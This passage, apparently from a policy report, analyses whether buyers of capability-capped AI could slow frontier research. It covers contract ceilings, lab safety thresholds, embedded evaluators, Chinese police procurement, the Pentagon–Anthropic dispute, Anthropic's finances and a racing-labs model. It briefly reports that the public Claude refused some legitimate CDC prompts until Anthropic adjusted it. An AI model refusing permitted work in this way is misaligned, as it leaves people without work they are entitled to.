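The last row is arithmetic, not a forecast. At 2,000 working hours a year, 2.8 million hours is 1,400 years of one person's work, and nobody has a test with tasks that long. Small changes in the doubling time also make a huge difference to the result. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a doubling time of 130.8 days for models released since 2023, which would give a factor of about 16,000 over five years. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. That is a small enough change for most purposes,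 but a 10% change either way from 3.6 months puts the five-year factor anywhere between 36,000 and 376,000.

After one year, the relative ceiling allows a system as capable as the best public model on the day of signing, and after two years it allows one ten times beyond that. A buyer who wanted the cap because they thought the original frontier was dangerous would by then be paying for something more dangerous. A frontier laboratory with such a contract could also raise its own ceiling by releasing a better model. And the two sides would have to agree on what the frontier is, which is difficult when laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released.

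A fixed ceiling stays clear, and old tests can still measure it, but the product falls further behind what customers can buy elsewhere. As ordinary customers left, the commitment would have to cover more of the price. The system would also become cheap to make, so a price that was fair at signing would soon be far too high. How much this matters depends on the job. A system that reads X-rays well will still read them well after other models improve, but a programming assistant limited to 2.7-hour tasks might have hardly any users within a year.

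Ceilings in some other fields probably go out of date more slowly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that faster progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none useful. But it is also hard to write a ceiling for work that computers can't easily check.

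On balance, a fixed ceiling is the better choice for a buyer worried about danger, as long as it applies to the dangerous abilities and leaves the supplier free to improve at the job the buyer wants done. The contract should probably also be shorter than the ten years that vaccine suppliers agreed to.

### Thresholds in developers' own policies

Developers already write something like capability limits into their safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 companies' policies and finds capability thresholds in nine of them, most often for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Seven also commit to testing that tries to bring out a model's full ability. A buyer would need the same kind of testing to check a limit.

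But a developer whose model crosses a threshold must normally add safeguards, such as better protection against theft of the model. It can keep developing and selling the model if the safeguards are good enough. Eight of the policies include conditions for halting development, but these too apply when safeguards are inadequate, so they don't commit a company to staying below the threshold.

Most thresholds are also too loosely worded for a payment to depend on them. METR notes that only xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, rely heavily on numerical test scores. OpenAI's "High" level for biology covers a model that can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021, and experts could reasonably disagree about what is meaningful. A disagreement of this kind arose in November 2026, when Cotra, who works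 at METR, concluded from its report that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to contract language. It calls for developers to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. A buyer could pay only for models below a particular tier. The contract should include the tier's definition, because all 12 companies reserve the right to update their policies.

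### Who could look inside a laboratory

A buyer can't learn what else the supplier is building by testing the delivered product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the related safety argument that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Checking a firm-wide restriction would require evaluators inside the company, and laboratories began to admit some in autumn 2026.

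Anthropic's terms are more generous. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories and decides what falls into them. Before METR published its assessment of research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and to describe what was missing.

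These redactions matter less to a buyer than to the public, because a buyer mainly needs a yes or no from someone it trusts who has seen the evidence. A financial auditor likewise checks a company's invoices without publishing them. The buyer should care more about who chooses the evaluator and what the evaluator may ask to see.

OpenAI's terms are tighter on both points. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI decides whether to grant any requests for more access. It can also request redactions, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models,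 although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused.

Apollo Research has a larger pilot, with six people for four months. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can't ask Apollo to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but considers it a retreat from the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also calls the programme much more restrictive than that.

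These evaluators all assess risks, alignment and safeguards, and none is responsible for confirming that a company has stayed under a capability limit. The nearest precedent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whole companies instead of single models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. But the companies took part voluntarily and approved which private facts METR could publish. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

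### Which limits a buyer could verify now

| Limit | Could a buyer verify it in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Yes, from the model file |
| Computation per answer | Yes, by running the model on its own machines |
| Narrow inputs and outputs | Yes, mostly, by testing and inspecting the software |
| Training computation for one model | Probably, if an auditor sees company-wide records |
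| No deliberate distillation from a larger model | Only partly, from records and interviews |
| A model that is narrow behind its interface | Only partly |
| A score below a set mark | Yes for the score, no for the underlying ability |
| Nothing above a set limit anywhere in the company | No |

The limits a buyer can verify most confidently apply only to the product. To enforce a firm-wide restriction, an evaluator would need the right to see every large training run, including those for models the company never intends to release. No laboratory is known to have given an outsider that right under a purchase contract.

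## Do buyers already influence what AI developers build?

Buyers have been writing conditions into AI contracts for years. The effect of their spending on research is easiest to see in China, where police departments bought facial recognition software from hundreds of firms in the 2010s.

### Police contracts for facial recognition

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms and matched them with almost three million government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019. They counted the software that each firm registered with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which requires firms to register new releases and major upgrades. They used a neural network to sort the products, based on their descriptions, into software for governments, for commercial customers, and with no clear intended user.

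Firms that win police contracts tend to be older and richer than firms that don't, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues compared winners with other winners. In 387 cases, a firm's first police contract came from a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) with more high-resolution street cameras per person than the median, and in 532 cases from a prefecture with fewer. Both groups got money, a government connection and a reference for future customers, but the first group got far more footage on which to train its algorithms. Adding up the study's regression estimates gives the change in each group's output three years after the contract:

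| First police contract | Extra commercial products | Extra government products |
|---|---|---|
| Prefecture with few cameras | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Prefecture with many cameras | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| Difference | 1.9 | 2.9 |

Some of these firms may have won contracts because they were already growing, so the first two rows probably overstate the contracts' effect. The difference between the two groups, 20.2% more commercial software and 51.9% more government software, is more reliable because the groups had been on similar trends beforehand. It remains after accounting for each firm's age, funding and past output, and after excluding contracts from Beijing and Shanghai.

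A public buyer clearly changed what these firms made, since government software grew the most. But the contracts also increased the firms' commercial output, which the police had not paid for. Treat product releases as a rough stand-in for research, and let commercial software play the part of frontier work. The redirected share is then

r = −1.86 / 2.91 ≈ −0.64

so for every three extra government products, the firms also released about two extra commercial ones.

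The explanation is that firms could use some of what they gained from the contract for both government and commercial products. In a simplified version of the study's model, commercial output depends on data and the algorithms trained on it (d), tools for handling data (t), and the staff assigned to commercial products (n₁). Government output depends on the same d and t, but on the staff assigned to government products (n₂). A police contract may move engineers from n₁ to n₂ (crowding out), but the new footage increases d for both kinds of product, and in these firms that gain outweighed the loss of commercial staff. Yang told Harvard Magazine (*Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage*, 2022) that firms don't have to choose between government and commercial work, because the same algorithm serves both. In the terms used earlier, s (the fraction of the work that is equally useful elsewhere)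 was high.

A follow-up study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), found that Chinese police bought more facial recognition after local unrest, and used the effect of weather on protests to check that the unrest was driving the purchases. Firms that won these contracts released 48.6% more software within two years, again including commercial products, and became three times as likely to start exporting. The study detected no losses at firms without contracts, which may even have gained. If the winners hired engineers away from these firms, it did not noticeably reduce their output.

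Both studies count products, and Beraja, Kao and colleagues acknowledge that most of these are small inventions that use a frontier technology without advancing it much. The police also had huge amounts of video of the same faces from different angles, which firms could hardly get elsewhere. A hospital system buying a capped medical model has similarly scarce data to offer, but a buyer of small general assistants does not. The hospital system's supplier might want to use the records to train a larger model as well.

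### What US agencies ask for

In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to prevent suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. It also told them to avoid contracts that would make it hard to change supplier. Chinese police contracts increased commercial output mainly by giving suppliers government data they could use to develop commercial products. If American agencies enforce the data rule, they will largely prevent their own contracts from having that effect. The memorandum exempts national security systems.

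Later rules concern how models behave. Under a July 2025 executive order and a December 2025 memorandum, language models that federal agencies buy must meet two principles, called truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A developer might meet them by adjusting a model's final training or its instructions. None of these rules gives a developer a reason to make a less capable model.

State governments ask for even less. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Governments Should Purchase AI to Ensure Fair, Transparent, and Accountable Use* analysed more than 1,000 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. It found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate, 5.3% addressed transparency and 2.4% addressed fairness and accountability. In a separate set of more than 600 state contracts, the median value was about $1 million, too little to make a large laboratory change its plans.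 But states often adopt a contract that another state has negotiated, so a specification for a capped system, good or bad, could spread without each buyer needing its own experts. Some of these contracts also run for a decade or more, far longer than a capability ceiling is likely to stay sensible.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The largest public dispute over the terms of an AI contract was about a developer's wish to limit what its customer did. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024 and Claude Gov, a group of models dedicated to national security work, in March 2025. The usage policy for defence customers was looser than the public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign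 intelligence but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to drop those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services. He met Anthropic on 24 February, praised Claude's capabilities, said that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and gave the company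 three days to agree.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a legal category for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also barred defence contractors from any commercial dealings with it.

The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, though it accepted that the department may choose whichever AI vendor it likes. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) noted that the second designation was still in force while Anthropic challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting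 of Anthropic* (2026) reported that this court upheld it on 25 September. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The outcome was still open in late November, but nine months of pressure had not made Anthropic give up its last two restrictions.

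### Terms changed, and so did some products

The department did get much of what it wanted. Anthropic abandoned most of its restrictions before the talks broke down, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the breakdown. Government customers also got a different product, Claude Gov, which only records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, while the public version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity. When the public version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners until the agency could use the model for its work.

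These are changes to terms of use and to a finished model's safeguards. Nothing in the court's account suggests that Anthropic changed its research to win the department's contract or in response to losing it. On 7 April, less than six weeks after the ban, the company announced a programme for using its new Mythos model in defensive cybersecurity. It must have begun developing Mythos long before the ban, so the timing is weak evidence of how the ban affected its later plans. White House officials then held talks with Amodei about working together on Mythos, which the court record calls productive, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model. Parts of the government wanted the more capable model even from a supplier that the president had told them to drop.

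This weakens the case for expecting governments to be natural customers for limited AI. The department used its buying power to remove limits, and it could do so partly because it had other vendors. A laboratory that insists on a limit risks losing the contract to a competitor without one.

The case is also relevant to how a buyer could enforce a capability limit. The district court found that Anthropic's restrictions on defence use were purely contractual, because the company could not see what the department did with Claude. Anthropic handed over a fixed model that it could not alter or shut down afterwards, and the department and its cloud providers tested every new version before using it. But this arrangement would suit a buyer of capped AI, who would not have to worry about the supplier replacing the capped model with a stronger one after the test.

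A government's promise to pay may be worth less after this dispute, because an advance market commitment works only if suppliers trust the buyer for years. Officials went from a $200 million agreement with Anthropic to a government-wide ban in less than eight months, and Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes a senior Pentagon official saying the designation still applied. A laboratory asked to build a permanent team around a government commitment would have good reason to want the money held in escrow.

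Hegseth's ban on dealings between Anthropic and defence contractors is the closest any buyer has come to using purchases to pressure a whole AI company. The California court found that the statute did not authorise the ban. A government that wanted a firm-wide restriction on frontier research would probably have to negotiate and pay for one, or pass a law.

### Governments that want more AI products

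Other public buyers are trying to increase supply. In November 2025 the UK government announced an advance market commitment for AI chips, promising up to £100 million (about $130 million) to act as the first customer for British start-ups whose hardware meets a performance standard. This is a pull incentive in AI, but the standard sets a minimum level of performance rather than a maximum. The sum is less than a tenth of the pneumococcal fund, and it would go to chip start-ups, which have no frontier researchers to reassign. If the scheme works, chips will be slightly less scarce, which would make redirection a little less likely.

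Poorer countries may eventually matter more as buyers. The Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*, published in August 2026, puts public procurement in low- and middle-income countries at 13% of GDP on average, or roughly $5.4 trillion a year. AI products are a small share of that now but will probably grow. The centre, a think tank that helped develop the original idea of a vaccine commitment, plans to consult experts in procurement and market design for a year and then produce tools to help governments buy better AI products and encourage firms to make them.

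If these countries spent 0.1% of their procurement budgets on capped systems, they would spend $5.4 billion a year, three times what Frontier's members have pledged in total for carbon removal. But thousands of separate agencies control that money, and most of them have more urgent needs than slowing frontier research in California. They are more likely to want a cheap diagnostic tool that runs on a clinic's own computer. That is a reasonable purchase and could well be a capped system, provided somebody pools the orders. However, the centre aims for better products and does not propose a capability limit.

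### When customers' accidents pay for safety

Private customers can push a developer towards safety without any government programme, because they lose money when a model produces harmful output. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this with one company that provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it is fined. In the basic version of the paper's model, the provider is not directly harmed.

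The provider still has a reason to prevent accidents. It first decides how much to spend on safety training, and then bargains with each agency over the fee for using the model. A safer model saves the agency money, so the agency will pay more for it. After agreeing the fee, each agency can add safety training of its own, using examples from its own business. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

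c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive accidents are, k is the agency's own safety training, n is the provider's, and β measures how quickly training reduces accidents. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples help an agency less than its own do.

The provider may invest too little because it does all of its safety spending before the bargaining and gets only part of the benefit. This is the hold-up problem from vaccine development in another form. Suppose that agencies pay a fixed subscription plus the cost of running the model, that they do some safety training themselves, and that training costs the provider and the agencies the same. With m agencies, and a provider whose bargaining power φ gets it a share φ of the gains, the provider chooses

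n = (m × φ × ρ)^(1/(1−ρ))

whereas the level that would maximise the whole industry's profit is (m × ρ)^(1/(1−ρ)), without the φ. Take ten agencies, ρ = 0.5 and φ = 0.5 (invented numbers). The provider chooses n = 6.25 when the best level is 25.

In this example the chatbots end up equally safe either way, because the agencies make up the difference. If each agency wants a total safety level of 10, it adds 7.5 units of training when the provider does little and 5 when the provider does its full part. Counting n = 1 as no extra training, the whole industry spends about 80 units in the first case and 74 in the second. The first total is higher because the agencies repeat work the provider could have done once for everybody. With enough agencies, the provider does all the safety training, so any shortfall on its part makes every chatbot less safe.

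The agencies would be better off if they paid the provider together for more safety work, but each bargains alone. A large joint purchase could solve this, and it is probably the best use of a purchase commitment that Tsoy's model suggests. However, the buyers would get a more reliable AI rather than a more limited one. Tsoy assumes that safety training never makes an AI less useful, so no customer in the model has to trade ability for safety.

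Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that become rarer with more training data. This exclusion matters because catastrophic risk is what leads people to want slower frontier AI development, and customers have little reason to pay to reduce it. A travel agency will pay to avoid a lawsuit over a refund, but it has almost no reason to pay for a lower chance of a disaster that would harm everybody, since it would bear only a tiny part of the loss and its payment would barely change the risk.

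### What customers choose when a cheaper model is available

Data from 2025 suggest that most business customers wanted the best model they could get. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, surveyed technical leaders for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. Over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, 11% had changed provider and 23% had done neither. Within a month of the release of Anthropic's Claude 4 models, 45% of Anthropic's users had moved to the new Sonnet model, while the share using the older Sonnet 3.5 fell from 83% to 16%. The two models cost the same, so this shows only that customers choose a more capable model when it costs no more. But Menlo also found that customers generally moved to the newest model even when the price of older ones had dropped sharply.

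OpenRouter is a service that lets developers send requests to hundreds of models. For its December 2025 *State of AI* report, it examined more than 100 trillion tokens of use. Models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share, although developers kept releasing new ones. Across all models, a 10% lower price was associated with only about 0.5 to 0.7% more use. At that rate, a subsidy that halved the price of a capped model would increase its use by about 4%.

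That figure is probably too pessimistic, because cheap models are usually weaker than expensive ones, so the comparison mixes the effects of price and quality. Halving the price of one good model could have a much larger effect. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly developers who like to try new models, and hospitals or banks may be more cautious. Still, the evidence is consistent with how US agencies behaved over Mythos. A subsidy would have to overcome buyers' preference for more capable models, and it would have the best chance in jobs that a small model already does well enough, where extra ability is worth little.

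### How far buyers' influence reaches

Buyers can influence prices. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1, partly because a government customer brings users and reputation that may be worth more than the lost fees. Buyers can also change how a developer handles their data, which uses it permits and how often its model refuses requests, but the developer can make all of these concessions without moving anyone off its frontier team.

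Customers may have pushed frontier research towards models that can write software unsupervised. Programming became one of the most profitable uses of language models, and laboratories now work very hard on such models. It is unclear how much of this effort is due to customers, since the laboratories also want these models to speed up their own research. If customers did influence the research, they pushed it towards greater ability and autonomy by paying for more of what the laboratories already wanted to build. No purchaser, public or private, is known to have persuaded a frontier laboratory to drop or shrink a line of frontier research.

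## Would a commitment slow frontier research or help pay for it?

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. In the first half of the year it took in $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on infrastructure and compute (chips, data centres and electricity), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Every 17 days, it took in as much as the $1.5 billion that donors pledged in total for the pneumococcal vaccine.

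Anthropic's revenue then kept rising. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports $16.956 billion for the third quarter, or about $1.5 billion every eight days. A buyer who spread $1.5 billion over ten years, the length of Gavi's supply contracts, would pay $150 million a year, less than Anthropic's average daily revenue that quarter.

| Anthropic in 2026 | Amount | $1.5 billion as a share of it |
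|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first half | $16.286 billion | 9% |
| Compute and infrastructure expense, first half | $8.945 billion | 17% |
| Revenue, third quarter | $16.956 billion | 9% |
| Cash, short-term investments and available credit, 30 September | $146.6 billion | 1% |
| New shares sold in November | $117.6 billion | 1.3% |
| Commitments to buy or lease, mostly compute | $895.4 billion | 0.2% |

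Press totals for the last row differ widely because the October filing left the overall figure blank and journalists added up different sets of deals. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $441 billion in its headline. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a range starting at $542 billion, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives as much as $750 billion, including leased chips. The amended filing of 2 November gives a total of about $895.4 billion, which includes deals Anthropic signed after the end of September.

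A $1.5 billion payment could still affect a company of this size if it provided something other income doesn't, such as certainty, or if the work it paid for used up something money can't quickly replace, such as chips.

### Guaranteed income and borrowing

Lenders care about how dependable a borrower's income is as well as its size, and most of Anthropic's income is not very dependable. Kahn reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. But Anthropic owes its cloud providers much of the money it has committed to them, however little its customers buy.

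Accountants measure the dependable part of a company's income as remaining performance obligations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) explains that these are revenue the company has not yet recorded, from customers' advance payments and contracts that customers can't cancel. Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of them in June 2026. A guaranteed purchase of $1.5 billion would have raised that figure by 14%, so the contract looks considerably larger relative to guaranteed income than to revenue.

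Anthropic already offers business customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend and no right to cancel. A public buyer who made the same commitment would give the company guaranteed revenue, which it now offers discounts to get.

To see what the promise could finance, suppose a buyer guarantees $150 million a year for ten years and a bank charges 8% interest. The bank could advance at most

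$150 million × (1 − 1.08⁻¹⁰) / 0.08 ≈ $1.0 billion

and less in practice, because serving the contract costs something. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for access to two data centres, so the loan would cover about 24 days of that one deal.

A guarantee also helps a laboratory buy compute more cheaply, because a company that knows its future demand can sign multi-year contracts. Compute under short-term commitments costs significantly more, and Anthropic named $5.0 billion of it as a main cause of its third-quarter operating loss.

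All of this applies more to a guaranteed purchase than to an advance market commitment, whose income is too uncertain for a bank to lend much against.

For Anthropic, though, the finance channel is probably weak, because the company does not need a contract for limited AI to get a loan. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) found that Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with more cash than Anthropic at the end of June. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit in September. In November it received another $91.6 billion from its public share sale (Anthropic, 2026), plus about $26.0 billion from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies. Most of those seven make chips or rent them out, so Anthropic’s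 suppliers are already eager to finance it.

Other developers have less money to spare. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion, based on accounts that a journalist obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. A company with losses that large depends on investors' confidence, which a long government contract could strengthen. The effect would be larger for a start-up trying to reach the frontier, because $1.5 billion might determine whether it can train a competitive model.

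The value of a guarantee also depends on the state of the market. Williams points out that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its commitments and could struggle if demand levels off. In a slump, a guaranteed purchase would help laboratories avoid cutting their research, so a buyer who wants a slower frontier would be helping to prevent a slowdown.

### Chips that serve customers can't train models

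The buyer has more hope of slowing frontier research through compute, because a chip that runs a capped medical model for hospitals isn't available to train the next frontier model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. The company also acknowledges that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had.

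Gan estimated from Anthropic's accounts that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 73% in the later period, went to research, model development, internal use and free users. The accounts don't separate these uses, so frontier research's share may be much smaller.

These shares also imply that each dollar of revenue required at most about 15 cents of compute. Serving customers took at most 27% of $8.945 billion, or $2.4 billion, and those customers paid $16.3 billion. At that ratio, a $1.5 billion contract would use about $220 million of compute. A capped system would probably cost less to run than a frontier one, but its price would also be lower, so its ratio could be higher or lower.

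Let P be the payment, c the cost of the compute that serves the contract, and g the fraction of the payment that the laboratory spends on more compute. If all the chips for the contract come out of research and all the new ones go to research, compute for research changes by

g × P − c

With c at 15% of P, research gains compute whenever the laboratory spends more than 15 cents of each contract dollar on compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 55 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue. At that rate, the $1.5 billion contract would pay for $825 million of compute and use $220 million, leaving about $600 million more for research compute.

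But that is an average, and the next dollar may have much less effect. Anthropic has plenty of cash, which weakens the finance channel and makes the compute channel more plausible. If a shortage of chips limits Anthropic, an extra $1.5 billion might not lead to any extra compute. Then g is close to zero and research loses up to $220 million of compute.

There are two reasons to doubt that a commitment would draw compute away from research. Anthropic obtained $5.0 billion of short-term compute in one quarter by paying more, so its supply is not really fixed. A laboratory short of chips can also turn away other customers, or raise their prices, before it takes any from research.

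Anthropic's first-half revenue grew fourteenfold between 2025 and 2026. According to Kahn, the cost of serving customers rose by 135%, to $2.4 billion. EconoTimes reports that total compute and infrastructure expense was $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025. Subtracting the cost of serving paying customers from total compute and infrastructure expense shows that spending on other uses rose from about $1.3 billion to $6.5 billion. That spending therefore grew roughly fivefold while demand rose, although investors' money paid for part of it.

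Gan cites estimates that research and development fell from about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025. A buyer hoping to crowd out research would welcome the smaller share, but the amount spent on research compute still rose if total compute spending grew by more than about 50%.

### What the frontier team learns from the work

Work on capped AI could produce data and methods that also help frontier research, much as the Chinese police contracts helped firms' commercial software. A laboratory might find a cheaper way to run models, build better tests, or collect corrections from doctors that improve its general model. It would benefit even if it hired a separate team for the capped work, provided that team talked to the frontier team.

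The gain to frontier research is probably largest for software. A better coding assistant, even one well below the frontier, can do routine engineering for the people building the next model, while a system that only reads X-rays can't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, and a warning that the company will lose to rivals if it fails.

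A related calculation suggests that buyers should find out s, the share of the work that is equally useful at the frontier, before they fix their terms. Gan's paper on compute considers a regulator who must set rules for safety research without knowing how that research works. In the main version, the worst mistake in setting them raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.9 percentage points. Learning whether safety work also advances capability would remove that increase completely, while learning whether safety work is unusually unproductive would not reduce it at all. Capped AI isn't safety research, but its buyer is just as unsure of s.

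### Who keeps a subsidy?

A buyer might subsidise use instead of buying systems outright, for example by paying $1 towards every million tokens that hospitals process with a capped model. The supplier receives the dollar but doesn't necessarily keep it, because competition may force it to lower its price. In the standard economic analysis, the supplier's share is

D / (S + D)

where D is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%, and S is the percentage by which supply rises when the price increases by 1%. Gan cites an estimate by Demirer and colleagues that D is just above 1 for language models in the short run. Taking D as 1.1, the shares are:

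| How easily supply can grow | S | Supplier keeps | Customers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spare chips | 0 | $1.00 | nothing |
| Some | 1 | $0.52 | $0.48 |
| Plenty, with many suppliers | 10 | $0.10 | $0.90 |

When capacity is full, the subsidy can't increase use, so it goes to the laboratory as profit. Buyers get more of it when many companies can supply the product. Small models run on ordinary rented chips, and anyone may host an open one, so suppliers would probably have to pass most of the subsidy on. They would keep more if only two or three frontier laboratories could meet the specification.

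Competition already lowers prices for frontier models. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, which suggests that even customers for frontier models would get at least part of a subsidy.

The supplier may also pass on its share of the money, because it has to rent chips from other companies. According to Forlini, Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic's compute, own part of the company, buy its models and compete with it. By November, Anthropic had committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud. SpaceX rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and uses the rest for its own AI, including training a model called Grok 5. A buyer who avoided paying one frontier developer could still pay two others through the supplier's rent.

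### A model of three racing laboratories

Even if a contract did take compute from one laboratory's research, the effect on the frontier would depend on how its rivals responded. Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three laboratories that start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to spend on research. A fixed 5% goes to safety work, and the remainder serves customers.

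A faster laboratory has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. But speed also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three laboratories, partly because it leaves less time to learn how to make each new system safe. Racing laboratories put 50% of their compute into research and finish in 18 months. Under a common rule set to maximise their combined value, they would put in only 0.06% and take 69 months.

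Gan compares the two cases by asking how much danger an extra month must remove before a laboratory accepts the delay. Write N for the number of laboratories, d for the monthly discount rate, κ for how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π for the prize's share of the industry's final value. A racing laboratory waits only if an extra month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

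N × d + κ × (N − 1) × π

With N = 3, d = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, that comes to 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under the common rule, the figure is 0.25%. Nobody can get ahead when everyone slows down together, so the contest term disappears, and the group counts all of the danger its speed creates instead of a third of it.

In this example, the contest accounts for most of the gap in risk between laboratories that choose separately and laboratories that follow a common rule. Without the contest, laboratories that still chose separately would take 55 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, compared with 6% under the common rule. That closes 91% of the gap, but the share depends on which cause is removed first. If each laboratory already counted all of the danger from its own research, removing the contest would close only 39% of the gap. The average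 of the two shares is 65%.

One laboratory can't achieve much alone. If it cut its research to the 0.06% that the common rule would require, its rivals would slow from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 57%. That drop is 27% of the improvement the common rule would bring. This result fits Mowshowitz's conclusion from Anthropic's filing that the company will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

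Most of the inputs are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75% probability of catastrophe and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the prize share and set κ to make racing laboratories spend 50% on research, so the model does not predict the 18 months. If the probability of catastrophe is 25%, removing the contest closes 44% of the gap on average. A common rule that cuts research to almost nothing is also hard to take literally. The model is much more useful for comparing incentives than for predicting dates.

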